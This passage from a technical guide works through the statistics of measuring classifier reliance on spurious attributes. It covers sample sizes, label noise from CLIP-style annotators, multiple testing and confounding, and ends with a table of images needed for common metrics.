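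These formulas assume that measured accuracies follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for groups of this size. Methods that guarantee their error rate without that assumption need many more examples. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) calculates that it takes 11,903 sentences to claim with 95% confidence that a language system is biased when the measured difference is 5 points. The usual formula gives about 1,540 even in the worst case, when accuracy is near 0.5. The intervals from the guaranteed method were probably wider than necessary, because in a test with as few as 100 examples they contained the true bias every time instead of 95% of the time.

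Computation limits how many images kernel tests such as HSIC can use. With all 10,015 skin images, each table of pairwise similarities would hold about 100 million entries, and the shuffling test would have to recompute the statistic a thousand times. The sample of 1,000 that Reimers, Penzel and colleagues used cuts each table to a million entries but makes the test less sensitive. For a plain correlation, the smallest value significant at the 1% level rises from 0.026 to about 0.08.

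### Errors in attribute labels

Large test sets often get their attribute labels from a text-image model such as CLIP, which marks each picture as showing water or not. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's, they shrink the gap:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "water" labels that are right + share of "land" labels that are right − 1)

As with attributes taken from captions, the shrinkage is severe when one attribute value is rare. Suppose a model labels the backgrounds of 1,000 waterbird pictures, 950 on water and 50 on land, and mislabels 5% of each group. It correctly labels about 48 of the land pictures "land", but it also gives that label to about 48 water pictures, so half of the "land" labels are wrong. The measured gap in the toy example falls from 0.20 to 0.10, although 95% of all labels are correct. Labelling a million more pictures in the same way would make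 the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.10.

If the labelling model and the classifier make the same mistakes, the gap can grow instead. Suppose both respond to wet grass as they would to water. Of 100 waterbirds on land, the classifier gets 72 right, and the labelling model moves 10 of those 72 to the water group. The classifier is then right on 62 of the 90 images left in the land group, or 69%, and the gap widens to about 23 points. For group labels that are only probabilities, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the bias that inaccurate probabilities cause in measures such as false positive rates, and uses it to calculate a plausible range that researchers can report with the result.

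### Testing many attributes

If a classifier uses none of the 20 attributes a researcher tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, brings that chance below 5%. Detecting a difference between 0.92 and 0.72 with 80% power takes about 54 images per group for one attribute and only about twice as many, 103, for twenty.

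Combining attributes leaves far fewer images in each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two classes make 2,048 groups, so the 5,794 test images of Waterbirds would average fewer than three per group. *meval* lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes can combine. It then displays the groups that rank highest on both the size of the difference and its statistical significance. These groups will tend to look worse than they are, because the ranking favors groups that did badly partly by chance, so they need to be measured again on new images.

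### Large samples and confounding

All the formulas above describe random error and don't account for differences in difficulty between groups. The classifier that ignores the background still has a group gap of 10 points because the conflicting birds are harder to recognise. With 100 images in each group, the gap is 10 ± 10 points, and a careful researcher would hesitate to call it reliance. With 10,000 in each group, it is 10 ± 1, which looks like conclusive evidence of reliance even though the true reliance is zero.

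Kawano and colleagues sampled conversations that users had rated, making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to appear as others, and then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the error in average satisfaction stayed the same, while the 95% intervals narrowed and contained the true average less and less often.

The table gives the number of images for common purposes, assuming accurate attribute labels and, except in the placebo row, perfect edits.

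| Metric | Purpose | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one group (0.72) | Estimate to ±5 points | 310 in the group |
| Worst-group accuracy, four groups at 0.80 | Keep the downward bias under 1 point | about 1,700 per group |
| Group gap (0.92 against 0.72) | Estimate to ±5 points | 423 per group |
| Counterfactual accuracy drop or flip rate (0.20) | Estimate to ±5 points | 246 pairs, each from a different source image |
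| Drop corrected by a placebo, edits damaging different images | Estimate to ±5 points | 369 source images, two edits each |
| Spurious gap, one class (0.90 against 0.70) | Estimate to ±10 points | 116 at each end |
| Spurious gap, average of 357 classes | Estimate to ±2 points | 10 at each end of each class |
| Within-class test, 1% level, 80% power | Detect 0.92 against 0.72 | 81 per group |
| Within-class test, 1% level, 80% power | Detect 0.92 against 0.87 | about 870 per group |
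| Within-class tests of 20 attributes, 5% level overall, 80% power | Detect 0.92 against 0.72 | 103 per group |
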